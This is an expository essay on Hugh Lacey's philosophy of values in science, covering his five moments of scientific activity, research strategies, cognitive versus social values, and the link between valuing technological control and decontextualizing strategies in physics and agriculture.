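# Hugh Lacey on Values in Science: The Moments of Scientific Activity and the Choice of Research Strategies

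## Lacey's model: five moments and the idea of a research strategy

Hugh Lacey is a philosopher of science and professor emeritus at Swarthmore College who has long collaborated with philosophers in São Paulo. Since the 1990s he has developed a model of where social values properly enter science and where they do not. Social values, which here include ethical and political values, are ideals of a good society, such as economic growth or social justice. Lacey divides scientific work into several kinds of decision, which he calls moments, and specifies which values may play a role in each.

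The model began as a reply to the value-free ideal, the view that social values should play no part in judging what science has found out. Carl Hempel, a leading logical empiricist, stated the ideal carefully in his essay "Science and Human Values" (1960). He argued that a value judgement can never be evidence for a factual claim. Wanting a vaccine to be safe, for example, is no evidence that it is. Hempel accepted that values lead people to take up research and choose particular problems. He also granted that they bear on how much evidence to demand before acting on a hypothesis, since some mistakes do more harm than others.

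Many scientists and philosophers hold a stronger view, which Lacey (1999), in *Values and the Conduct of Science*, formulates as a "no-values" principle. It says that social values should play no role in the choice between theories or in setting the direction of fundamental research. Lacey accepts the part about theories but rejects the part about direction, because he believes that no reform of the natural sciences could make them comply with it.

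Because he keeps half of the principle, commentators disagree about whether he counts as a supporter of value-free science. Vacura (2018), in *Lacey's Concept of Value-Free Science*, lists him among its main living supporters and cites the philosopher Heather Douglas to the same effect. Chau (2015), in *Far from Value-Free*, thinks this is a misreading, given how many roles Lacey gives social values elsewhere. Chau's reading is the better one. The traditional view denies social values a role both when scientists judge theories and when they adopt a general way of doing research. In *O modelo da interação entre as atividades científicas e os valores* ("The model of the interaction between scientific activities and values"), Lacey and the São Paulo philosopher Pablo Mariconda (2014) deny them a role only in the judging of theories.

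Lacey's claim goes further than Hempel's concession that values help to pick problems. Everyone grants that a government may fund cancer research ahead of the study of beetles, but Lacey holds that values also influence which kinds of hypothesis and evidence researchers treat as scientific. In an interview, *Hugh Lacey’s Model to Analyze the Relationship between Values and Scientific Endeavor* (Meckien, 2014), he says that the heirs of logical positivism rarely saw that there was a choice to make. Their notion of a scientific theory already included the limits of one way of doing research.

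### From three moments to five

The earlier version of the model, which Lacey (2003) presents in *Existe uma distinção relevante entre valores cognitivos e sociais?* ("Is there a relevant distinction between cognitive and social values?"), has three moments: adopting a strategy, accepting theories and applying scientific knowledge. A strategy is, roughly, a rule about what kinds of theory and data a line of research will deal in. Social values may count when people adopt a strategy and when they apply knowledge. When scientists accept a theory, only the data and the cognitive values count. Cognitive values are the qualities that make a theory a good bearer of knowledge, such as fit with observation and explanatory power. In *The Behavioral Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Lacey (2003) draws the same division for psychology and related fields. He holds that a value may be the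 primary reason for working under a strategy and still have no part in the decision about what to accept.

A decade later, the model had five moments instead of three. In *O modelo das interações entre as atividades científicas e os valores*, the fuller of their two statements from that year, Lacey and Mariconda (2014) distinguish adopting a strategy (M1), doing the research (M2), evaluating theories (M3), disseminating results (M4) and applying knowledge (M5). The numbering can confuse readers who compare the texts, because in 2003 "M2" meant accepting theories and "M3" meant application.

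At M1 researchers decide what general kind of phenomenon to study and what kind of theory and data to use. Social values may count in this decision, even heavily. A group that cares about the survival of small farms has a good reason to choose methods that can show how small farms survive. But the strategy has to suit the phenomena, and in the long run it has to be fruitful, meaning that it keeps yielding theories that pass at M3. If it yields none after a fair trial with decent resources, Lacey sees a compelling reason to drop it, whatever values it was meant to serve.

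M2 is the conduct of the research itself. Within the chosen strategy, researchers pick the particular objects they will study, and social values may guide their choice. Values also set limits on the research. Lacey and Mariconda place ethics committees at this moment because the rights of experimental subjects outrank the worth of the data. Lacey told his interviewer that the hope of a Nobel Prize can do good if it keeps people working on hard questions. Some values at M2 protect the judgement that comes later. Institutions that include researchers with different outlooks, and get them to criticise one another, may catch errors that a uniform group would miss. Some people rely instead on a scientific ethos of honesty and disinterest, and Lacey and Mariconda do not decide between the two approaches.

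At M3, scientists judge whether a theory belongs to established knowledge about some domain. Social values have no legitimate role in that judgment, but they may help explain why the theory was available to judge, since they helped to select the strategy under which it was developed. To explain why agronomists know so much about high-yielding maize, a historian may well have to mention what seed companies wanted, but an agronomist cannot appeal to this to defend a claim about the maize.

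M4 covers specialist publication, the teaching of new researchers and communication with the public. Social values affect who gets to know what. Governments classify results for military reasons, and companies keep secret the results they have paid for. Lacey and Mariconda do not endorse these practices. Secrecy can withhold data needed for a sound judgement at M3.

At M5 people act on what science has established, and social values play a role throughout, because every application serves somebody's ends. An accepted theory can show that a device works and why, but whether anyone ought to use it also depends on harms, risks, benefits and alternatives. Claims about these are often not established when people have to act, and Lacey distinguishes endorsing such a claim from accepting it. To endorse a claim is to judge it well enough supported to act on, given the harm if it were false.

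Lacey insists that the numbering from M1 to M5 does not give a chronological order. The moments differ in what people have to decide and in what counts as a good reason for the decision. A research team might deal with three of them in a single meeting, and researchers may have to return from a later moment to an earlier one. Suppose plant scientists have established that a modified seed survives a certain herbicide, and a company proposes to sell it. Whether farmers across a region should plant it is a question for M5, and the answer depends on empirical claims about soils, neighbouring plants and rural livelihoods. Neither the theory behind the seed nor more research of the same kind will typically settle those claims, as Lacey and Mariconda observe of risk claims in general. To answer the question at M5, researchers have to return to M1, adopt a strategy that can address the risks, carry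 out the studies and submit them to judgement at M3. Applications can also influence M1 before they exist, since researchers frequently adopt a strategy because they expect it to lead to applications that will serve certain interests.

Because of this separation, a person who doubts none of the results about the herbicide can still object on political grounds that nobody studied the risks of the seed.

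### What a strategy does

Lacey and Mariconda define a strategy by two functions. It limits the kinds of theory that researchers will consider, and with them the available concepts, models, analogies, experiments and simulations. It also selects the kinds of data that researchers will seek and report, including which aspects of a phenomenon they will observe. Lacey (1997) had already pointed out in *The Constitutive Values of Science* that the two functions depend on each other, because a theory stated wholly in measurable quantities needs observations stated in such quantities, and researchers who collect only such observations will have little use for any other kind of theory.

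Newtonian mechanics, molecular chemistry, quantum mechanics and genetics each have their own strategy, but all of these belong to a family Lacey calls decontextualizing strategies. Researchers using them represent phenomena in terms of underlying structure, process and law, apart from any place the phenomena have in human life, society or an ecosystem, and gather mostly quantitative data by measurement and experiment. Context-sensitive strategies include some of that context in what is studied, and they are not reducible to decontextualizing ones. Lacey's simplest example is an arrow. A physicist explains its flight best by ignoring the archer, but arrows are also things people aim, and physics cannot explain why the archer aimed at that target.

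Lacey takes his main examples from farming. In his 1999 article, he poses two questions about a crop. The first is how to maximise production under conditions (fertiliser, pest control, water, machinery and seed) that growers can replicate widely. The second is how to produce the crop so that everyone in the region has a balanced diet, while strengthening local agency and well-being and sustaining the environment. Both questions call for systematic empirical work, and the answers to both must be judged by the same standards.

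In the laboratory, researchers treat the seed as the carrier of a genome. They sequence it, insert a gene, raise the plants with measured doses of water and nitrogen, and record survival and yield. They can learn that plants with the new gene resist a particular insect and how much this raises the harvest. Because they leave so much out, they can also expect the finding to hold wherever growers reproduce the conditions.

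On the farm, researchers who care about local well-being treat the same seed as part of a working system. They too record yield, but they also record the beans grown between the rows, the state of the soil after several seasons, who eats the harvest, and whether the family saved the seed, traded for it or had to buy it. They might learn that a modest variety feeds the household better in a mixed field than a high-yielding one does alone, or that the high-yielding one leaves the farmer in debt. More careful laboratory work would not reveal either finding, because laboratory researchers don't collect the necessary data. Lacey makes a similar point about ownership. Seeds become more fully commodities as biotechnology spreads through agriculture, but researchers confined to decontextualizing strategies treat this as an externality rather than a research result.

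An agronomist who lays out standard plots in a farmer's field and measures only tonnes per hectare is still following the laboratory's strategy, so the difference between the strategies is not one of location. The two bodies of findings do not contradict each other, since the seed may have both sets of possibilities, although Lacey adds that a society may not be able to realise both on a large scale at once. Researchers on the farm will also want to borrow from the laboratory, and Lacey does not object. He defends a plurality of strategies in which the decontextualizing ones remain central.

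Lacey's terms have changed over the years. In 1997 he wrote of a "constraint/selection strategy" and called its dominant form the "materialist strategy". He still used "materialist" in 2003, but by 2014 he had replaced it with "decontextualizing". The interview of the same year uses the looser term "alternative strategies" for what he and Mariconda call context-sensitive strategies. Lacey first called the outlook that prizes ever wider control over natural objects "Baconian control", after Francis Bacon, then the "modern valuation of control" in 1999, and finally "the values of technological progress". Dropping "materialist" made his terminology clearer, because the word suggests the doctrine that nothing exists but matter, which a scientist may reject while working under a decontextualizing strategy.

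### Which values are cognitive

The model stands or falls with the idea that some values belong to the judging of theories and others do not. Lacey gives the two kinds the same general shape. To hold something as a social value is to want society to have it in a high degree, to believe that it helps to make a society good, and to be disposed to act accordingly. For a cognitive value, put "accepted theory" in the place of "society". The list in Lacey's 2003 article has six entries:

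- empirical adequacy, or fit with the data;
- explanatory power;
- consilience, the drawing together of evidence from separate fields;
- a minimum of ad hoc hypotheses, patches whose only job is to save the theory;
- the power to identify what possibilities the phenomena allow;
- the resources to explain why earlier theories succeeded and failed where they did.

He does not present the list as closed, and the statements of 2014 mention consistency and coherence as well.

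In 1997, Lacey set out two conditions that a criterion must meet to be on the list, and he repeated them in his book *Is Science Value Free?* (1999). The criterion must be needed to explain theory choices that scientists actually made, and one must be able to defend its cognitive importance, above all by showing that it serves the aim of science. The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin, from whom Lacey takes much of his approach, thought the historical record was justification enough. Lacey disagrees because scientists may have made some of those choices, knowingly or not, on grounds that had nothing to do with knowledge.

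Certainty and social usefulness both fail the conditions for being a cognitive value. Certainty fails because scientists have no method that can produce theories known for certain, and nobody can sensibly demand of theories what no theory can have. Social usefulness fails because a cognitive value must not keep scientists from considering theories that might do well on the other cognitive values. In some fields, people have required theories to serve a favoured social outlook, and this has blocked theories that had shown the usual cognitive values well elsewhere. Lacey treats this as an empirical finding and allows that someone might yet discover a set of social values without this effect. He also points out that usefulness presupposes knowledge. People who want only useful theories can restrict which theories they develop at the outset, but they still have to find out by the ordinary standards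 whether any of those theories is right.

Fit with a strategy is harder to classify. A modern physicist will not consider a theory that explains the motion of planets by the planets' purposes, so fit with a decontextualizing strategy helps to explain scientists' choices and easily meets the historical condition. Lacey argued in 1997 that whether it meets the other condition depends on the aim of science. Fit with such a strategy looks like a cognitive value if the aim is to represent the structure, process and law that underlie phenomena, but not if the aim is to learn what possibilities are open to things, including those that appear only in their human and ecological settings. Lacey preferred the second, wider aim. He tentatively concluded that fit is a condition that frames how scientists interpret the cognitive values on the list, rather than another item on it. For example, a researcher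 looking for a mechanism will understand explanatory power differently from one who wants to know why a village gave up a crop.

The 2003 article provides the basis for a firmer argument, which applies the test that ruled out social usefulness to a theory's fit with a decontextualizing strategy. People ordinarily explain actions by the agent's beliefs and purposes, and theories in such terms may explain a good deal. A rule that admits only decontextualized theories would exclude these theories before anyone had tested them. Lacey does not rule out that brain science will one day replace such explanations, but he remarks that nobody could establish this without developing the rival theories and comparing the two.

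Much of Lacey's case for several strategies depends on not counting fit with a strategy as a cognitive value. If fit with a decontextualizing strategy did count, a theory about sustainable farming would be at a disadvantage at M3, however well it matched its data. Impartial judgement would then favour one strategy, and arguing for others would mean arguing for lower standards. Lacey considers fit at M1 instead, so that theories from different strategies can be judged by the same standards at M3.

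The model's weak point is its reliance on a stated aim of science. Lacey admits that his statement of this aim is open to dispute, and a note to his 2003 article leaves open whether cognitive values vary with the strategy. If they did, the roles of M1 and M3 would be harder to separate. Vacura makes the related complaint that the many rival lists of cognitive values reflect an unclear idea of what a cognitive value is. Other philosophers, including Helen Longino, doubt that cognitive and social values can be distinguished at all.

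### Impartiality, neutrality and autonomy

People who call science value free usually have three ideals in mind at once. Lacey separates them, and he does not treat them alike.

Impartiality concerns the acceptance of theories. Scientists correctly accept a theory for a domain of phenomena if and only if, given relevant and sufficient data from that domain, it shows the cognitive values to a high degree and to a higher degree than its rivals. They correctly reject it if and only if some theory inconsistent with it does better by the same measure. Because acceptance is relative to a domain, physicists can accept classical mechanics for a range of bodies and speeds and remain free to reject it elsewhere. In the version from Lacey's 1999 book, which Vacura reproduces, the rivals a theory has to beat include theories developed under other strategies. A theory may lack competitors because it is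 so good, but if it lacks them because nobody funded the alternatives, Lacey would not yet call its acceptance impartial.

Neutrality concerns the use of knowledge. It requires that science provide something to inform the practices of every value outlook that people can viably hold in a democratic society, and that scientific knowledge as a whole serve these outlooks more or less evenly. The second requirement applies to knowledge as a whole because single results seldom serve everyone. A cure for a disease comes close, but a herbicide-resistant seed suits only some farms. Lacey and Mariconda warn against confusing this ideal with the logical point that no value judgement follows from an impartially accepted theory. That point is true but proves nothing about use, since a theory that makes no reference to profit may still be useful chiefly to people who seek it. Lacey thinks that present-day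 science falls well short of neutrality. His remedy is to let more values in at M1, so that groups with different outlooks can each get knowledge relevant to their purposes, whereas the usual remedy is to keep values out.

Autonomy requires that no value outlook settle questions of method or the standards for judging knowledge, that no privileged outlook shape the priorities of science as a whole, and that scientific institutions be able to resist outside pressure. Lacey finds this ideal the hardest to state, because research depends on other people's money and outside influence can never vanish. He therefore has to distinguish influence from interference, and he concedes in the interview that allowing influence while excluding interference is difficult. His own M1 adds to the difficulty because, if social values may help to choose strategies, method is not autonomous in the old sense, as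 he said outright in 2003. The 2014 definition refers instead to freedom from disproportionate influence, which leaves room for many outlooks provided that none dominates. Lacey and Mariconda defend autonomy only as far as it strengthens impartiality and neutrality. They also name a further ideal, comprehensiveness, according to which scientists may in principle investigate any phenomenon.

### Why the aim of knowledge cannot choose a strategy

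Lacey gives social values a role at M1 because he thinks the aim of knowledge is too general to determine which strategy scientists should adopt. This is his reply to an objection that someone who accepts the points above could still raise, that scientists want knowledge and so should adopt whichever strategy yields it, leaving justice and economic growth to politics.

Lacey states the aim of science broadly. Scientists seek theories that express a well-confirmed, empirically grounded understanding of more and more phenomena, and in principle they exclude nothing relevant to human experience or social life. But a research team with only this aim would not know which questions to ask, what kinds of possibility to look for, what sort of explanation would satisfy them, in what terms to describe their observations, or who should take part. An exact count of the kernels on every maize cob in a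 district and an account of why the district's children go hungry would both be true and well supported, and someone who wanted only truths would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

Lacey concludes that cognitive values alone cannot decide which strategy to adopt. Researchers use these values to rank theories they have already put forward, against data they have already chosen to collect. They can judge whether a theory is empirically adequate only after settling which observations it has to fit, and settling that is part of adopting a strategy.

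A critic may answer that we can at least compare strategies by their yield, and choose the one that produces the most well-confirmed theories in the least time. Lacey thinks the aim of science pulls both toward quick, recognisable success with proven methods and toward neglected phenomena, where the first theories will look crude and narrow. Decontextualizing strategies have been very successful by the first measure, and Lacey grants that a rule to develop theories of that kind has high cognitive value. He objects to a rule to develop only such theories, because it works against the aim of leaving no phenomena out. He attributes the popularity of this restriction to the value that modern societies place on control.

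The argument shows that something besides the cognitive values must enter at M1, but not that it has to be a social value. Curiosity or the availability of an instrument might be enough. Lacey's wording allows for this, since he says that the choice often cannot do without moral and social values and that researchers sometimes adopt a strategy for other reasons. In 1997 he treated intellectual interest as a ground distinct from practical control, though he was not convinced that the two stay separate in actual institutions. Critics have charged that he overlooks the significance of basic science, and Lacey (2018) set out to answer them in *Roles For Values In Scientific Activities*. The argument does show that researchers break no rule of good science when they adopt a strategy for the sake of a social value, as long as they judge the resulting theories impartially. This applies both to values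 that Lacey shares and to values that he opposes, and the resulting theories have to meet the same test at M3. For example, a company may back biotechnology to commercialise agriculture, and a farmers' movement may back agroecology, the study of farms as ecological and social systems, to preserve biodiversity.

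## Modern physics: how valuing control favours one kind of strategy

Since the seventeenth century, natural scientists have used decontextualizing strategies almost exclusively. We would expect more variety if researchers may choose a strategy for the sake of almost any social value, and Lacey thinks that the success of these strategies alone cannot explain their dominance. Physics is a good place to examine his explanation because these strategies first succeeded there and philosophers of science have long treated physics as the exemplary science.

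### Galileo's ball

For centuries European universities taught the physics of Aristotle, in which a stone falls because it tends to move towards its natural place at the centre of the universe. Lacey (2006), in *The Social Location of Scientific Practices*, contrasts the teleological and sensory categories of this physics with Galileo's mathematical and mechanical ones. Aristotelian physicists described motions by their ends and things by how they appear to the senses.

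In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo reports letting a bronze ball roll down a smooth groove in a sloping wooden beam. He had no clock precise enough to time the descents, so he let a thin stream of water run during each one and weighed the water. The ball rolled four times as far in twice the time, and nine times as far in three times the time. So if time is divided into equal intervals and the ball covers one unit of length in the first, it covers three in the second, five in the third and seven in the fourth. The same proportion held at every slope he tried. In modern notation, the distance is s = ½at², where t is the time and a is the acceleration, which depends on the slope.

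The formula has no term for the ball's colour or price, who cast it or why anyone would roll it down. Galileo used only lengths, times and the tilt of the beam. Newton added mass and force, and could then describe a cannonball and the Moon in the same terms. His description leaves out the gunner, like the archer in Lacey's example of the arrow, and treats the house that the ball hits only as a body that stops it. Lacey doesn't consider this a flaw in the theory. In *Reflections on science and technoscience* (2012), he counts the theory as scientifically certain for projectiles and for most planetary motion.

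Galileo could find his proportion only because he controlled the conditions. He smoothed the groove, fixed the slope, chose the starting point and repeated the descent many times. Lacey (2007), in *On the Aims and Responsibilities of Science*, calls this "objective dislocating". Experimenters take things out of the environments that people share with them in daily life and put them into a setting built for the experiment, where human intentions have no effect once the experimenters have started the process. They can therefore describe what happens without mentioning anyone's intentions. Lacey adds that more research of the same kind cannot always establish whether the result also holds outside the laboratory.

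A law found in this way can also serve as instructions. Someone who knows how the distance depends on slope and time can predict where the ball will be, or choose the slope that will bring it to the bottom at a given moment. According to Lacey, the control that people value in technology is the same kind that experimenters demonstrate when they manipulate things. Astronomers are a partial exception, because they share the physicist's vocabulary and instruments but cannot control the planets whose motions they measure.

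### What Lacey wants to explain

Lacey wants to explain why modern scientists have privileged decontextualizing strategies, using them almost exclusively and ignoring or playing down the possibility of fruitful research under other strategies. His 2012 explanation is that these strategies are remarkably fruitful, that adopting them and holding the values of technological progress reinforce each other, and that the dominant social, economic and political institutions embody those values. He does not use social values to explain why the theories developed under these strategies succeed.

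Lacey (1999), in *Scientific Understanding And The Control Of Nature*, had earlier described this mutual reinforcement with a term borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber, an "elective affinity" between the strategies and an outlook on the control of nature. The Brazilian philosopher Marcos Barbosa de Oliveira (1998), in *A epistemologia engajada de Hugh Lacey* ("The engaged epistemology of Hugh Lacey"), explains why Lacey needed so loose a term. If scientists adopted the strategies simply as a means to control, every well-confirmed theory should have a practical use and every technical innovation should come from scientific theory, but neither is true. Oliveira adds that Lacey himself regards this as the most controversial point of his 1998 book. Six commentaries accompanied the 1999 article, and in his reply, Lacey (1999), in *On Cognitive And Social Values*, again defended the distinction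 between the two kinds of value.

Lacey allows for exceptions to this thesis in his other 1999 article, where he says that researchers with a specific question may have good reason to use a decontextualizing strategy that has little to do with valuing control. Galileo's question seems to be an example, since anyone who wants to know how far a ball rolls in a given time has to measure lengths and times, whatever they think about controlling nature.

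### The values of technological progress

Lacey traces the outlook to Francis Bacon, who in the early seventeenth century tied the study of nature to power over it. But people in every culture control natural objects when they plough, cook or build, and Lacey sees nothing peculiarly modern in that. What he finds distinctive is how highly modern societies rank control. His fullest statement comes from 2020. There Lacey, in *Os valores do progresso tecnocientífico e os pressupostos da sua sustentação* ("The values of technoscientific progress and the presuppositions of holding them"), lists six things that holders of the outlook value highly:

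- exercising control over natural objects;
- increasing the human capacity for such control through new science-based technology;
- using this technology in more and more areas of life, and organising society around it;
- doing the research that makes it possible;
- defining human, social and ecological problems in terms that allow this research to contribute to a solution;
- maintaining the networks, and the ways of living and working, that the technology needs.

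People who hold these values do not systematically subordinate them to others. They can consistently make exceptions, such as wanting to ban biological weapons, but they ordinarily presume that new technology is legitimate. Once tests have confirmed that an innovation works and standard risk studies have found no serious danger, they think people may introduce it without delay, and they don't ask its promoters to show that no better alternative exists. Someone who welcomes an innovation only where it fits with social justice or a sustainable environment has a different outlook, even if both people accept the same innovation.

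### How the strategies and the values support each other

Oliveira counts five relations between decontextualizing strategies and the valuing of control in Lacey's 1998 book, and describes two that run in opposite directions. Theories developed under these strategies tend to yield successful technology, so anyone who values control has a reason to favour them. Technology in turn supplies the apparatus for experiments. Galileo could experiment with a beam and a stream of water, but most experimental physicists today need equipment that earlier physics made possible, and they often produce new technology in building it.

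Lacey's articles describe further links, including one through the activity of research. People who hold the outlook see expanding control as a primary way for modern human beings to express themselves, and as a way to develop creativity, initiative, rationality and boldness in the face of risk. Experimental physicists practise these virtues in their daily work, so they can live by the values of technological progress even when a particular experiment produces nothing useful.

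Beliefs about what natural objects are also link valuing control to this kind of strategy. Physicists describe things without referring to their value. Someone who also believes that physics reveals things as they really are can easily conclude that they have no value in themselves and acquire it mainly as resources for human projects. Controlling them then seems to fit the facts, and each working machine seems to confirm this.

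Valuing control also favours this kind of strategy in a more tangible way, through money and institutions. Institutions that prioritise economic growth supply the material and social conditions for research aimed at innovation much more than for other approaches. Scientists train in the methods laboratories use and then look for work in laboratories. Lacey thinks even basic research benefits, because its sponsors trust that many of its results will eventually be useful.

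People also rebuild their surroundings to suit this knowledge. An electrical grid or a factory floor reproduces some laboratory conditions on a large scale. Lacey describes a spiral in which, as more of the world comes to resemble a laboratory, more of what physicists find applies to it, and demand for the same kind of research grows.

The links through instruments, funding and the built environment are easier to document than those through self-expression and belief, which would require studies of what scientists and the public think. Lacey also holds, as a general thesis, that value outlooks and suitable strategies reinforce each other, and he includes agroecology and the values of local well-being. If so, there is a larger gap, because mutual reinforcement alone cannot explain why one pair became dominant and another stayed marginal. Most of that explanation has to come from the institutions.

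### Capital and the market

On Lacey's account, the institutions that matter most today embody the values of capital and the market: economic growth, competition, profit, private property and private control of production. He calls these institutions the main bearers of the values of technological progress. The two sets of values again support each other. Firms develop technology because it brings growth and competitive advantage, while people value growth partly because they expect it to bring better technology. Most technological objects are also for sale, which makes it hard to separate the two sets of values in practice.

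They are still distinct, as Lacey shows by separating two senses of control. A physicist who manipulates a beam of electrons controls it in the first sense. A company that owns the patent on a device controls it in the second, because it can make the device serve its own interests. It is possible to value the first kind of control and reject the second, as the Soviet Union officially did, and its physicists used much the same strategies as their colleagues in the West. Lacey does not make this comparison, but it fits his view that the values of technological progress favour decontextualizing strategies whatever other values accompany them, while the accompanying values influence which objects researchers study.

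Lacey illustrates the market's influence with the example of a vaccine. A company that pays for research on a disease may steer it towards a profitable product even when a cheaper line of research is open. Both lines would use decontextualizing strategies. Sometimes the values of capital and those of technological progress conflict outright, as when drug companies take little interest in curing the diseases of the poor. Someone who cared only about technological progress would want a cure, because it would extend human control over nature. Lacey warns that in practice the values of technological progress may become subordinate to those of capital. Oliveira complained in 1998 that Lacey asserted the connection between control and capitalism but explored it relatively little. The articles of 2012 and 2020 partly address this complaint.

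### What holders of these values have to believe

Lacey does not regard values as mere preferences that are beyond argument. Suppose somebody values the spread of new technology into more and more areas of life, and also accepts that this spread has caused extensive suffering and failed to serve many people. Unless they can add that every alternative would be worse, Lacey thinks they have contradicted themselves in practice, though not in formal logic. Values of this kind therefore rest on factual beliefs, and evidence against the beliefs is a reason to revise the values. He named five such presuppositions in 1999 and four in 2012. The list of 2020 has eight:

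- Control is the characteristic human stance towards nature, and the one that lets people realise their distinctive capacities most fully.
- Control is most effective when decontextualized research informs it, because such research shows how the world really is, has unequalled standing as knowledge and is useful everywhere.
- New technology, especially technology that comes from such research, increases the human capacity for control.
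- Taking part in this research and development is an essential way for modern people to express themselves and cultivate their virtues.
- The spread of the technology improves human lives and benefits people in general.
- It can help to solve virtually every social and ecological problem, including those it causes, and for most of them there is no equally promising solution of another kind.
- Transforming places and ways of life so that decontextualized knowledge applies easily to them serves everyone's interests.
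- The values of technological progress are universal and widely held, and no outlook that departs from them has significant prospects in the foreseeable future.

Lacey thinks these are mostly factual claims that researchers could investigate. The beliefs about benefits and solutions seem the easiest to investigate. Researchers can compare regions before and after they adopt a technology, ask who gained, and look for problems that people solved better by other means. No number of successes would fully confirm the claim about virtually every problem, but a few clear failures would damage it.

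Lacey thinks the claim that technology increases the capacity for control is ambiguous. It could mean that everybody gains control, or that some people gain more control over things, often by controlling other people, who then have less. He thinks the experience of industrial societies supports the second reading. But if the first belief on the list is right, and control is central to human fulfilment, then technology that takes control away from many people can hardly benefit people in general, and those who hold the outlook would have to give up part of it.

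A survey could establish how many people hold these values, and Lacey denies that everyone does, since many groups rank justice, democratic participation and sustainability above them. Forecasts about which outlooks have a future are much harder to check. In 1999 he also named a possible exception to testability, the belief that in controlling objects people deal with them as they are in themselves. The belief that control is the characteristic human stance is almost as hard to test. Lacey calls it the most fundamental of the eight beliefs and concedes that "control" has no clear definition. People also respect, cultivate, admire and conserve natural things. No study seems likely to settle which of these attitudes is the characteristic one, although the belief could lose plausibility as evidence about other cultures accumulates.

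To investigate any of the beliefs on this list, researchers need concepts such as benefit, risk, harm and people's interests, which have no place in theories developed under decontextualizing strategies. They therefore also have to use context-sensitive strategies. Lacey sees a hint of paradox in this, because people who want to justify giving priority to one family of strategies have to get their evidence from another. If nobody does this research, the absence of evidence against the beliefs does not support them. Context-sensitive research can still be quantitative. A statistician who asks whether infant mortality fell after villages got electricity, and among which families, may work almost entirely with numbers, but she has kept the social setting in the study.

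### Materialism, success and curiosity

Other explanations of why these strategies are privileged do not appeal to the valuing of control. Satish (2017), in *Challenging the View That Science is Value Free*, a review of Lacey's 1999 book, finds two in the book: the belief that all phenomena come from underlying structure, process and law, and the strategies' record of success. A physicist might add that she works out of curiosity, with no practical aim.

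A materialist can say that the privilege reflects what exists. If the world consists of structures and processes that obey laws, only theories about such things can be right, and scientists who look for anything else are wasting their time. Lacey replies that materialists today mostly defend their view as an extrapolation from established science and its likely growth. But that science was already restricted to decontextualizing strategies, so they cannot use materialism to justify the restriction. He holds that a well-confirmed theory describes what phenomena can do insofar as structure, process and law determine it, but gives no reason to think that the phenomena have no other possibilities.

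This argument rules out materialism, at least in the form Lacey discusses, as a justification for these strategies, but materialism could still explain why physicists favoured them. People act on beliefs that they have defended with circular arguments. If physicists favoured these strategies because they believed nature was nothing but matter in lawful motion, that belief explains their choice, however poorly supported it was. Lacey could answer that the belief belongs to the outlook he describes. In 2020 he includes a version of it, adapted from Descartes, among the things people presuppose when they treat control as the proper stance towards nature. That makes materialism part of his own explanation, and he would then have to show how much valuing control explains without it.

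The success of decontextualizing strategies is the stronger rival explanation, and Lacey accepts it as an integral part of the answer. But he says it explains only why scientists use these strategies on a large scale, not why they neglect others. Comparing their success with that of other approaches is also lopsided, because the others have had much less support.

A defender of the strategies can fairly reply that research money is limited, and that scientists who have seen a method succeed in mechanics, then in electricity and then in chemistry may reasonably bet on it in the next field. This induction probably explains much of the strategies' privilege, and Lacey's reply does not address it. But it does not explain the further judgement that other kinds of research fall short of being science, or that the questions they address can wait. Success in mechanics is weak evidence about questions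 that nobody has used the methods of mechanics to answer.

Within physics, success may be nearly the whole explanation. It is hard to imagine a physicist learning more about how bodies fall from a context-sensitive study. Lacey's thesis has more to explain where people expect other sciences to resemble physics. He notes that ecologists, evolutionary biologists, psychologists and social scientists have worked under other strategies within modern science. The biological concept of adaptation to an environment, for example, does not fit easily into a decontextualized description. The work of these researchers shows that the privilege was never complete, and success in physics does not fully explain why their fields have lower standing as models of science.

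Lacey tests the appeal to curiosity on quantum entanglement, a case that seems to favour it. Measurements on two entangled particles give matching results even when the particles are far apart. In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived an inequality that limits how closely the results could match if each particle carried its own properties and neither could influence the other. Experimenters later found correlations that exceed this limit. Lacey quotes the historian of physics Peter Galison, who says that quantum physicists had grappled with entanglement for over eighty years and that it had seemed about as far from any application as theorising could get. Now governments, companies and armed forces want to exploit it in computers. In Galison's example, a search for a secret password that would take an ordinary computer a million steps might take a quantum computer only a thousand, the square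 root of that number.

Lacey holds that mutual reinforcement is compatible with a range of aims, so he does not conclude that physicists who studied entanglement were really seeking better computers. Some scientists want applications, while others want understanding for its own sake and see applications as a welcome by-product that helps secure funding. Still others expect understanding to prove useful eventually, without knowing how or when. Applications may be a very distant prospect, as he thinks they largely were until the middle of the nineteenth century.

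This makes curiosity compatible with the thesis, but it does not show that the valuing of control had anything to do with Bell's work. And if the image of the horizon lets useless physics support the thesis because it may become useful one day, while useful physics supports it already, then no piece of physics could count against it. Lacey's account allows a better reply. People are as curious about why a village prospers as about why two particles behave alike, so curiosity gives them no reason to treat one inquiry as a model of science and the other as marginal. Curiosity may well explain why Bell took up his question, but it does not explain which curious people get laboratories. The expectation of eventual usefulness plausibly does, although national prestige probably plays a part too.

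### Causing, sustaining and justifying the privilege

In *Review of Hugh Lacey, Is Science Value Free?*, Caruana (2005) finds the argument convincing and summarises it as the claim that scientists adopt these strategies because they reinforce the modern values of control. This "because" could mean that valuing control originally caused scientists to favour the strategies, that it keeps the strategies privileged now, or that it makes their privilege reasonable.

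A claim about origins would have to be supported by studying what seventeenth-century natural philosophers wanted and who paid them. There is some evidence for it, since Bacon connected knowledge with power over nature and Galileo opens *Two New Sciences* with a conversation about the Venetian shipyard. But if applications remained as distant as Lacey says until the nineteenth century, they can have done little to encourage the use of these strategies in the first two hundred years. People may have adopted the strategies in the hope of applications, but historians would have to show that they did. Lacey's claim of an elective affinity does not depend on how the strategies originated.

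The claim that valuing control sustains the privilege of these strategies has the best support. Lacey points to governments and firms that defend research budgets on the grounds that science leads to innovation, which brings competitive advantage and growth, and to institutions that value patents highly. The claim could be true even if the strategies became dominant for different reasons, such as religious beliefs about a lawful creation. One could test it further by looking at what happens to a field's funding when the field seems less likely to produce applications.

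Lacey's wording on justification has misled some readers. In 1999 he explicitly made social values central to the rational grounds for the privilege, not only to its social explanation. This can sound like approval, but he meant that valuing control would make the privilege reasonable if the factual beliefs behind it were well supported. In 2012 he wrote that the privilege is easy to explain, and that explaining it does nothing to justify it ethically. He doubts that the beliefs are well supported, largely because of the evidence about genetically modified crops. Even if they were, he argues, they would justify giving priority to decontextualizing strategies only in some fields, because the beliefs themselves need investigation by other means.

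### Behaviour analysis

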